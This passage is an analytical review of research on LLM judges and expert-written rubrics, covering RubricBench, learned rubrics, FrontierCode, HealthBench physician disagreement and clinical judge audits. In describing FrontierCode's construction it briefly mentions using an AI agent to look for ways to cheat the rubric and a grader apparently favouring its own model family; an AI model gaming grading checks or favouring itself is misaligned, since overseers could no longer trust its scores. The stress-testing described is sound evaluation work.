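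More computation didn't close the gap between model-written and human-written rubrics. When GPT-4o mini wrote 32 rubrics per instruction instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Revising the rubric repeatedly didn't help either. But Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria picked at random from the full set, and 85.3% with up to eight.

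The researchers also gave the rubrics to two people with experience in evaluating language models. On 100 of the pairs, these evaluators chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubric, but only 61% of the time with one that Gemini had written. They might have done better by ignoring Gemini's criteria, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how they did without a rubric. The result still makes it unlikely that the automated judges were simply bad at using rubrics.

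In one example, the model-written criteria missed that a request was unrealistic. A user asked for Java code to translate SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that works quite differently, and wanted the code to "handle all the cases". The human annotators knew that this was unrealistic, so they required an answer to acknowledge it, define which queries it would support, and provide code for those. The model-written rubric applied the demand literally, and also required a specific software library and design pattern that the user hadn't mentioned. Of the two answers, the model's criteria favoured the one that claimed to handle everything but converted only part of SQL. The other answer acknowledged the problem and covered a defined subset, and the human criteria favoured it.

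If asked, GPT-5.1 or Gemini could probably have explained why no short program can translate every SQL query. So the model may well have had this knowledge but not used it when writing the rubric. This is closer to Collins's relational knowledge, which a good question can bring out, than to knowledge that is hard to put into words.

The model-written rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. More than half of the models' criteria matched none of the human criteria. Zhang and colleagues call these "hallucinations", which seems too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. But a long list of minor requirements can outweigh the one that matters.

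Judges also made mistakes with the human rubrics, choosing the wrong answer in 15 to 27% of pairs. In one case, a criterion required a complete replacement for a function in a program. The judge identified one answer as only a partial fix but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers to a question about drinking water met every criterion, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. The annotators had treated some criteria as essential without saying so and had given no rule for ties.

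It is unclear how far this applies to doctors or lawyers. The annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields. They had evaluated language models before and knew the benchmark's subjects, but they weren't licensed professionals writing about their own practice. Many of their criteria are also common sense, such as asking for the interest rate before calculating someone's savings over 30 years. A model might do better at listing what a published clinical guideline requires, or worse at guessing a profession's unwritten norms.

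The researchers also deliberately kept difficult pairs, which had complex instructions, flawed reasoning behind a plausible conclusion, or a worse answer that looked better because it was longer, tidier or more confident. That explains how a judge without a rubric could do worse than chance.

### Learning criteria from examples

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly matched the human rubrics on RubricBench without asking anyone to write criteria. Their method learns criteria from preference labels:

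1. A language model looks at pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a public collection in which people marked the better one, and proposes criteria that would tell the two apart.
2. The system merges duplicates and stores the rest, about 1,000 criteria, in a bank.
3. A small neural network learns which criteria are relevant to which instructions. The system also learns a general weight for each criterion.
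4. The system collects the pairs that it gets wrong or only barely right. A model writes new answers that are plausible but worse than the preferred ones, and proposes criteria that would expose them. The weights are then fitted again, for three rounds in all.

To compare two new answers, the system picks the six most relevant criteria and calculates

F = Σ αᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

Here αᵢ is the relevance of criterion i to the instruction, wᵢ is its general weight, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the answers on that criterion. If only one answer passes, that contributes 1 in its favour, and the judge's preference adds or subtracts 0.25. If F is positive, the first answer wins.

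With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the learned criteria reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself. GPT-5.4, a newer judge, reached only 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. Four other judges scored 77.4 to 82.4% with the learned criteria.

The learned and human rubrics got almost the same score but often succeeded on different pairs. On 307 of the 1,147 pairs, only one of the two led the judge to the better answer. In one pair, the user wanted a model to polish a personal statement for graduate school. The learned criteria favoured an answer with neatly organised suggestions over one that contained the revised statement, because they covered clarity and structure but not whether the answer had done what the user asked, which the human rubric included. On safety, the human rubrics were still clearly ahead, at 92.5%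 to 83.8%, though the difference is only about seven pairs.

Part of the success may come from training on HelpSteer3, which is also one of the collections from which Zhang and colleagues took their test pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose text overlapped with their test sets, but the method could still have learned the preferences of the people who labelled both. A profession would have to supply its own labels. Experts would need more than 1,200 hours to label as many comparisons as the training set contained (36,591), at two minutes each.

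Sun and colleagues also tested the method on three general benchmarks with more ordinary pairs, where it made little difference. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the learned criteria. Rubrics the model wrote itself lowered the average to 78.5%. The gains of more than 20 points on RubricBench therefore apply to pairs chosen to mislead a judge, and gains on a typical mix of answers are likely to be much smaller.

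RubricRAG reuses rubrics that experts have already written. For a new HealthBench question, Dhole's program finds 20 similar questions and shows their physician-written rubrics to a language model, Qwen3-14B, which writes a rubric for the new question. To test the generated rubrics, Dhole had a smaller model grade physicians' answers to 300 questions, once with the generated rubric and once with the physicians' own. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 when Qwen3-14B saw no examples, 0.466 with randomly chosen examples and 0.545 with similar ones.

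Choosing similar questions helps less than it appears to. The best result came from a version that wrote its rubric without reasoning first, whereas the other two versions used reasoning. With reasoning switched on, the best version's correlation was 0.495.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with medicine. For the woman in labour, the rubric the model wrote without examples deducted 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management" without professional care, which, taken literally, penalises a safe answer. The mistake seems to have been common, because the average score was slightly below zero with such rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians' rubrics. Even randomly chosen examples raised the average to 0.397, probably because they showed the model how the points work.

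The rubric that the model wrote after seeing similar questions was more practical. It covered preparing for transport and looking after the mother while she waits. But none of its 12 criteria mentioned the umbilical cord or techniques that she couldn't perform on herself. Most concerned the transfer to a larger hospital, so an answer that handled the transfer well would earn credit for it several times. Dhole found the same redundancy in many other rubrics.

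### A maintainer's objection becomes a criterion

As METR's study showed, software maintainers reject a good deal of code that passes tests. Many of their reasons are unwritten norms. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe an unusually thorough attempt to write those norms down. They work for Cognition, which sells coding agents. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects prepared 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. By comparison, attorneys spent about four hours on each question in *Legal Research Bench*.

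Each task has a rubric that combines several kinds of check. Ordinary tests run the new code. If the AI agent has written tests, the system also runs those on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much. An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability and fit with the project's conventions. The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and all other solutions receive a weighted score.

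One task comes from a C++ project that checks the structure of data files. The program printed warnings from many places in its code, and the maintainer wanted a single function, LOG_WARNING, to print all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function and used it, but for multi-line messages it sent only the first line through LOG_WARNING and printed the rest directly to the error output.

This makes no difference to the user now, because LOG_WARNING prints to the same place. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of each long message would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. No test of the program's current behaviour can detect this, since that behaviour is correct. The maintainer made it a blocker for any part of a long message to bypass LOG_WARNING.

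It took the maintainer's expertise to foresee the risk, but a judge can check the resulting criterion by reading a few lines, without understanding why it is there. Lu and colleagues don't report whether a judge without the criterion would have raised the same objection. A strong model might have, because programmers generally try to keep a decision like this in one place.

The benchmark was hard for the models of June 2026. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 13.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 4.7%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Models improved quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 29.3%, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

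Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects than version 1.1 and applies stricter criteria for correctness and design. Cognition published scores for the same models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
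| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that passes every blocker can still lose points for style, so these scores are not merge rates.

Fewer than 8 points separated the six models on version 1.1, but the spread was almost 22 on version 2.0. Version 2.0's stricter criteria may have exposed weaknesses that version 1.1 missed, or the models may differ mainly in how they cope with larger tasks. The developers could also have tuned their models to the kind of work that version 1.1 rewards. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

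Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's own model by citing the model's FrontierCode 1.1 score, which was within one point of Claude Fable 5.1's at a much lower price. To its credit, Cognition also published the version 2.0 results, in which SWE-2 came last of the six models. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks and rubrics, which the company keeps private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a summary by an independent research group, takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard, so it isn't a separate measurement.

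The most useful check would be to have maintainers review new patches without the rubric and compare their decisions with the rubric scores. Lu and colleagues write that maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria, and that the benchmark has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. They don't report how often maintainers' own decisions match the scores.

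### Weights and exceptions

Even a long list of good criteria can leave out how much each one matters. *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria and counts them all equally. Physicians from leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these answers met only about 10 criteria on average. GPT-5.1, a stricter grader than the physicians, found that the 11 language models met 12 to 16. The models may have written better answers, but a busy doctor also leaves out points that seem unnecessary for a particular patient, and a rubric with equal weights counts each omission as a fault.

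Such a rubric also favours longer answers, which have more chances to meet its criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on medical material, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. After they adjusted for answer length, the gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6.

Weights also matter a lot in the learned rubrics. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, the largest drop from any change they tried. The human rubrics on the same benchmark did well without weights, probably because the annotators had listed only the criteria they considered essential.

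HealthBench gives each criterion its own points, but adding them up can still understate a serious omission. The positive criteria for the woman in labour are worth 75 points. An answer could list the common complications and warning signs and explain the recommended measures for a long labour, a prolapsed cord and heavy bleeding, but never tell her to call for help or prepare for a transfer. It would earn 38 points and lose 10, for a score of 37%, which is about the average for physicians' answers in Dhole's test. A physician would surely consider the omission far more serious than that score suggests.

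The blockers in FrontierCode solve this problem, since one serious fault brings the score to zero. They work less well when the seriousness of a fault depends on the rest of the answer. For example, advice on stopping a haemorrhage is valuable to someone waiting for an ambulance, but dangerous if she takes it as a reason not to call one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, defines a rubric partly by its division into "mutually independent units". This makes each criterion easy to check but leaves no natural place for a rule that applies only in combination with another. An expert can write such a rule as a separate criterion, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

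Experts also leave out exceptions that seem obvious to them. In the same HealthBench rubric, an answer gains 7 points for advising that "light pressure" may help a long labour progress, but loses 10 for recommending "light abdominal pressure" to stimulate contractions. In the first criterion, the physicians may have meant pressure on the back, which can ease labour pain, but they didn't write that down. A judge that reads "gentle pressure" in an answer needs some obstetric knowledge to decide which criterion applies, and the difference in points is enough to change the result.

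### Criteria that experts find while grading

Some criteria are missing because the expert hadn't thought of them yet. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also discover their criteria by grading. The teaching experts described earlier had the same difficulty with a chatbot's criteria.

Sun and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that looking at real answers helps. Their method normally asks a model which criterion would distinguish two given answers. When they instead asked the more usual question of what makes a good response, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 73.5%. The model had the same examples to learn from, so comparing answers seems to have produced criteria that the general question did not. The test used a language model, not human experts, but a maintainer would plausibly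 also find it easier to object to a particular patch than to list every possible objection in advance.

The maintainers who worked on FrontierCode used sample solutions as they wrote their criteria. Each one tried to earn a passing score with a deliberately lazy or incorrect solution, which exposed gaps in the rubric. They also wrote a valid solution that differed from the standard one, to check whether the rubric was too rigid, and four more meant to earn different scores. An AI agent looked for further ways to cheat. Reviewers could send a task back at any stage, and most tasks were revised several times. This presumably accounts for much of the 40 hours.

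An expert who sees answers before writing criteria may give too much weight to a particular mistake, or write a criterion that only one style of answer can meet. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues did not show their annotators the answers. A developer could get some of the advantages of both approaches by letting experts revise a rubric using one set of answers and then testing it on different answers.

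New models make new mistakes, so even a carefully revised rubric becomes incomplete. Opus 4.8's habit of splitting warnings surprised the FrontierCode team, and a later model may have another habit that no maintainer has seen. The judge won't report it unless a criterion covers it. To find such gaps, an expert has to keep reading some of the answers the judge scores highly and write down what is wrong with them.

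## When experts disagree with one another

Most of the comparisons so far treat the expert's verdict as the standard and count an automated judge's departures from it as losses. But experts also disagree with one another. When maintainers reviewed human-written patches that their projects had already merged, they rejected about a third of them. If much of this variation is random, an automated judge loses nothing useful by failing to reproduce it.

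### The case for noise

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas. The professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites a later review of 136 studies, in which the formula did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

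A 1970 experiment by Goldberg is even closer to automated judging. Twenty-nine clinicians read personality-test profiles and decided whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted their verdicts from the eleven test scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's own approach the same way every time.

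In their book *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide this kind of unwanted variation into three parts. Level noise means some people are generally stricter than others. Pattern noise means a person is strict about some cases and lenient about others in a way colleagues don't share. Occasion noise means the same person judges the same case differently on different days. Occasion noise can be large: *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists saw the same samples twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

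Some automated judges behave much like Goldberg's formulas. The small model trained on physicians' decisions about Chinese medical cases agreed with each group of physicians more closely than the groups agreed with each other. Fan and colleagues compared an automated judge and one expert with the remaining experts on Swiss law exams, and the judge was closer to them. One would expect both results if experts share a standard and each adds some random error.

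However, Meehl compared how well formulas and clinicians predicted outcomes that could be checked independently, such as whether a person reoffended. LLM judges are mostly assessed on how well they predict what experts will say, so a judge can be perfectly consistent and still repeat the experts' shared mistakes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the research on formulas as covering cases where the outcome and the information used to predict it are both numerical. An AI answer to a patient's question comes with no numbers of either kind, and someone has to decide what to look for in it. The research gives good reason to expect a lot of noise in expert labels, but it doesn't show that what an LLM judge leaves out is noise.

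### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein studied people who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has learned them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

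Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the cues they were using. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a panel of doctors who treat adults might well have outvoted the nurses.

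Annotators rarely get feedback on their judgments. An expert who marks an answer "safe" doesn't normally find out whether anyone followed it and came to harm. Even labelling a thousand answers may not improve the expert's judgment, so the skill has to come from other work, where feedback varies by profession. An emergency doctor often learns within hours whether a patient who looked well really was. Software maintainers keep working with the code they merge, although a bad design may take a year to cause trouble. A lawyer may never learn whether a contract clause would have held up, because most contracts don't end in court.

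An expert's skill may also fail to transfer to the annotation task. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A doctor who can recognise a seriously ill patient at the bedside may have little idea how a stranger will act on 300 words of advice from a chatbot, since few doctors have watched that happen. The doctor's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a mistaken intuition feels much the same as a sound one.

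An expert's dissenting label deserves more weight when it concerns something the expert has often seen turn out well or badly, such as a drug combination or a type of software change, than when it rests on a guess about how readers will react.

### How physicians disagreed on HealthBench

HealthBench has the largest public set of expert labels on AI answers, with 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. For each verdict, a physician read a conversation, a model's response and one of 34 criteria, and recorded whether the response met the criterion. The verdicts cover 29,511 such combinations, and the physicians disagreed about 22.5% of them.

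To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and fitted the model

verdict = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

The physician effect, a form of level noise, measures how lenient each physician is in general and accounts for only 2.4% of the variance. The criterion effect, which reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others, accounts for 15.8%. Neither effect explains the remaining 81.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points, so the disagreement does not come from a few unusually harsh or generous graders.

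Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole remainder to pattern and occasion noise, but some of it must come from differences between cases, because their model has no term for the case. If one response plainly meets a criterion and another plainly fails it, physicians will agree about both, yet the difference between the two still counts towards the remainder.

The physicians' disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two physicians disagree about 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the physician effect leaves about 59% of the total variance for disagreement over particular cases.

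| Source of variation in the verdicts | Share |
|---|---|
| How lenient the physician is in general | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician is applying | 15.8% |
| Other differences between cases that physicians agree about | about 23% |
| Disagreement specific to the case | about 59% |

Disagreement over particular cases is still by far the largest part of the disagreement, and the researchers could hardly predict where it would occur. A model using features such as response length and the criterion's wording had an AUC of 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. One using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, did no better than chance.

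Missing information was one of the few things that made a clear difference. Physicians had separately tagged many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer, and 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant context. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were about 2.55 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context. For true medical uncertainty, the odds ratio was 1.01, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 1.25, so a small effect is still possible.

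Physicians may disagree more when details about the patient are missing than when the medicine is unsettled. They can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good answer should admit it. But without the patient's age or medication, each physician has to imagine the patient, and they may imagine different ones.

Disagreement over missing information may not be noise, because judging which missing fact matters is part of an expert's job. The group of criteria on seeking context caused the most disagreement, at 30.0%. These criteria may explain part of the effect of missing information, since the comparison doesn't appear to hold the criterion constant. In any case, the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

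These data can't show how much of the remaining disagreement reflects knowledge. Most cases (94%) had exactly two graders, and a one-to-one split looks the same whether one physician noticed a hazard or misread the answer. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

The small physician effect isn't evidence against special knowledge. A cardiologist who spots one dangerous drug combination in 200 answers is not a strict grader overall, so that insight would be counted as unexplained variation, along with careless mistakes.

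Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether grading within one's own specialty affected disagreement and found no effect, but they acknowledge that the test was weak. They didn't know the physicians' specialties, so they had a language model assign a specialty to each conversation and assumed that each physician belonged to the one they graded most often. On average, that specialty made up only 42% of a physician's cases. Even a good test of this kind could show only whether specialists disagree more than others, and we still wouldn't know whether they are right.

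### Texts that divide models and people

If disagreement comes from unclear texts or instructions, people and models should disagree about the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) tested this with classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage concerns fiscal policy. Thirteen language models and three human coders each classified the same 100 texts from each study, using the same written instructions, and 165 crowd workers classified a selection of the texts.

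The models tended to disagree more about texts on which the coders split. In the seven studies where the coders agreed most, two randomly chosen models would have given different labels for roughly 8% of the texts on which the coders were unanimous, and 25% of those on which they split. Crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the coders.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. In one study, researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the coders were the researchers and had already read the texts once.

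Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence when a person and a model disagree. That seems right for their material, but the coders were doctoral students applying written rules without training for the tasks, so they had little special knowledge that a model could have lost. In a small but reassuring check, five subject specialists labelled some of the texts from two of the studies, and they disagreed with the coders no more than the coders disagreed among themselves.

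The researchers also suggest that a developer could run several models and send the texts on which the models disagree to people. This should find many unclear cases without people having to review every text, but it can't find a hazard that every model misses, because the models would agree about that text.

### How closely a good judge should agree with noisy experts

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from each occupation compare the models' work with a professional's, which took more than an hour per comparison on average. They also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Agreement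 averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and the grader.

A gap of five points may suggest that the grader is almost as good as an expert, but the noise account implies something less flattering. Suppose that one piece of work really is better in each pair, that each expert recognises it with probability q, and that the experts' errors are independent. Ignoring ties, two experts then agree with probability

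q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this equal to 0.708 gives a q of about 0.82. A judge that was always right would therefore agree with an expert about 82% of the time, well above the 70.8% rate at which experts agree with each other. By the same reasoning, a grader that agrees with experts 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time.

Random error among experts therefore can't explain why the automated grader agrees with experts less than they agree with one another. The grader must either make more errors than an expert or apply a different standard. The Swiss and Chinese automated judges did agree with experts more than the experts agreed with one another, but they had a model answer or a detailed list of criteria.

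This calculation is only an illustration, because experts also share mistakes and sometimes want different things from the same piece of work. The grader did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was biased towards models from its own family. The grader's figures are from 2025, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer ones, so a grader built on a model from late 2026 may well do better. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, where experts might have had the greatest advantage.

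### The outvoted specialist

In a hypothetical case, a woman with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, asks a chatbot about ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic prescribed for her urinary infection. The answer correctly explains when to take it and what to avoid eating with it. Two general practitioners mark the answer as safe, so it is labelled safe by majority vote, even though a neurologist marks it as unsafe because ciprofloxacin can worsen the muscle weakness and even affect breathing.

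Suppose the three doctors rate 100 answers. They agree on 95, and the other five contain hazards that only the neurologist notices. A judge that misses all five hazards agrees with the majority label 100% of the time, while the neurologist and a judge that catches every hazard each agree only 95% of the time. A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would therefore pick the one that missed the hazards.

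Adding raters could make this worse. If nine general practitioners rate the answers instead of two, the neurologist's label looks even more like a mistake. A developer who controls quality by removing the rater who agrees least with the others would remove the neurologist.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for questions from a mock Thai bar exam. Three real examiners and 26 language models scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All had the question, the official grading rules, the model answer and the candidate's answer.

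Three of the answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but didn't cite the decisive provision, an exception that protects people who deal with the company in good faith. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and scored these answers 1, 1 and 2. The other two examiners scored them between 6 and 8. The grading rules don't specify how serious such an omission is.

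None of the 26 models reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Twenty-two gave the three answers an average of between 5 and 8 points, and three gave an average of between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and it wasn't consistent. Three of the strongest models, which the researchers examined more closely, mentioned the missing provision every time but penalized it less than the strict examiner did.

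The three strong models also agreed with one another much more than the examiners did (alpha 0.77 for the models, 0.36 for the examiners). Without the three disputed answers, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. A developer who saw only the first pair might conclude that the models were far more reliable graders, but most of the gap came from one examiner's view of one omission. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a judge by its agreement with the panel builds in the majority's reading.

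The strict examiner may have been wrong. A lawyer who reaches the correct result without the decisive provision may only have guessed well, but the other examiners may have been sensible to reward the rest of the reasoning. Only one examiner dissented, over three answers to one question. Still, the automated judges lost a considered professional view, and losing it would have raised their agreement score.

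### Telling knowledge from noise

The simplest check is to have experts rate some of the same answers again after a few weeks, mixed in with new ones. If the neurologist marks the ciprofloxacin answer as unsafe both times, occasion noise is an unlikely explanation. The strict Thai examiner passed a weak version of this test by giving low scores to three answers with the same fault while mostly agreeing with colleagues on the other two questions. However, repeat ratings don't show whether a consistent judgment reflects an insight or a fixed eccentricity.

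If two neurologists independently name the same hazard and general practitioners reviewing the same case don't, the neurologists' agreement is unlikely to be chance. To make this comparison, researchers need to record each rater's specialty and choose which raters see each case. Doing so would also have made the specialty test on HealthBench much stronger. Even then, the specialists' agreement may reflect a shared professional habit that doesn't help patients.

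Raters who discuss a case before the final label can examine the dissenter's reason. If the general practitioners look up ciprofloxacin and change their verdicts, the dissenter knew something they didn't. Researchers should keep the labels from before and after the discussion, because a senior or persuasive colleague can also talk a panel out of a correct view.

Language models have the same difficulty. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, had groups of three models label material from finance, law and biomedicine. Whenever the models disagreed, each received the others' reasons and labelled the item again, up to twice. Accuracy rose, but some final labels were wrong even though at least one model had initially given the correct one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-4o and Gemini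 2.0 Flash changed theirs more readily but not reliably to the correct one. Newer models may handle such discussions better.

Klein developed the premortem, a method that could make dissent easier. Members of a project team imagine that their plan has failed, and each spends two minutes writing down why. Annotators could likewise assume that a patient followed the answer and came to harm, then write down why. The neurologist's objection would then be a response to the task instead of a challenge to two colleagues.

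None of these methods proves that the dissenter is right, but later outcomes can if the hazard is common enough to show up in the records and nobody has acted on the labels in the meantime. For rare hazards, researchers could plant known ones in answers, such as dangers documented in official drug warnings, and have specialists, generalists and automated judges rate the same answers. If specialists caught more of the hazards than the other raters at the same false-alarm rate, their dissent on ordinary answers would deserve more weight than a majority vote gives it.

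## How a loss goes unnoticed in monitoring and training

A majority vote can remove a specialist's knowledge from the labels before anyone tests a judge on them. Expert knowledge can also disappear later, when a developer compares a judge with good expert labels, finds that they mostly agree, and replaces the experts with the judge. Overall agreement can be fairly high even if the judge can't detect one kind of fault.

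### A judge that finds no omissions

Take an invented case in which an AI tool writes 1,000 clinical notes and an expert finds every fault in them. The judge flags 90% of the notes with a false statement and 5% of all the others. On average, this gives:

| Notes | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a false statement | 100 | 90 |
| Contain only an omission | 150 | 7.5 |
| Sound | 750 | 37.5 |

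The judge and the expert both reject 97.5 notes and both accept 712.5, so they agree on 81%. The judge rejects 13.5% of the notes and the expert rejects 25%, so they would agree by chance on 0.135 × 0.25 + 0.865 × 0.75, or about 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.81 − 0.6825) / (1 − 0.6825), or 0.40.

The judge flags 5% of the notes with an omission and 5% of the sound ones, so its verdict doesn't help identify which notes have omissions. A developer might still conclude that the judge is as good as a second clinician, because two clinicians in the medical studies described earlier often agreed with each other no better than the judge agrees with a clinician.

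The judge looks even better if notes with omissions are left out of the validation set. On the remaining 850 notes, agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.76. MEDEC, the collection of physician-labelled clinical texts, is an existing validation set without omissions. Fox and colleagues point out that all five of its error types replace something right with something wrong.

The judge can also mislead a developer who uses it to compare two versions of the tool. Suppose a new version produces half as many notes with false statements but twice as many with omissions. The share of notes the judge flags falls from 13.5% to about 9%, although the number of faulty notes rises from 250 to 350.

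### Averages and easy tests

Averaging over criteria can hide a weakness in the same way. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models from 2025 as judges of German texts from a university hospital. They measured agreement with experts using Gwet's coefficient, a relative of kappa. On summaries of nursing records, agreement averaged over all criteria was between 0.69 and 0.86, but on accuracy alone it was between 0.45 and 0.68.

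The researchers also worked out what would have changed if a judge had replaced the expert panel. They used GPT-OSS-120B, given worked examples, because it had agreed with the experts comparatively well. Its score differed from the panel's in 57.2% of cases. That rate alone isn't alarming, since experts also often differ by a point on a five-point scale.

The direction of the errors is more worrying. On summaries of medical reports, the judge's scores were 1.31 points too high for conciseness and 0.66 too high for accuracy, but 0.48 too low for thoroughness. A hospital that accepts any tool the judge scores above a fixed level for accuracy would therefore accept some that its own clinicians would reject.

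The judge did worse when comparing two texts. Experts chose a human-written discharge summary over a model's in 84.6% of comparisons, chose the model's in 7.4%, and rated the rest as ties. The judge chose the model's in 33.7%.

Pakull and colleagues also found that adding detailed rules to the prompt made the judges' scores for single texts less like the experts', while adding examples of expert scores usually helped. Written criteria improved many of the judges described earlier, so the effect of added detail varies and a developer has to test each new prompt.

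Another way to overestimate a judge is to validate it only where someone has already written the correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models and three human annotators compare 1,994 answers with correct ones. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.801, and 27 of the models agreed with the annotators about as well or better. Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, reached 0.811, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 0.792. An old and fairly small model did this well, so the task probably requires little specialist knowledge.

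The same judge can do much worse without a correct answer. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 and clinicians used a 1-to-6 scale to score the output of AI tools that help patients decide how urgently they need care. Clinicians had written reference answers for one of two kinds of output. On that kind, GPT-5.2's average score was 0.15 points below the clinicians' when it had the references and 0.39 below when it didn't. On the other kind, which had no references, it was 1.21 below.

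A developer who validated this judge only with references would have expected a small difference and got one eight times as large. The lack of references explains only part of the increase, because even without references the judge was closer to the clinicians on the first kind of output.

### Judges that repeat each other's errors

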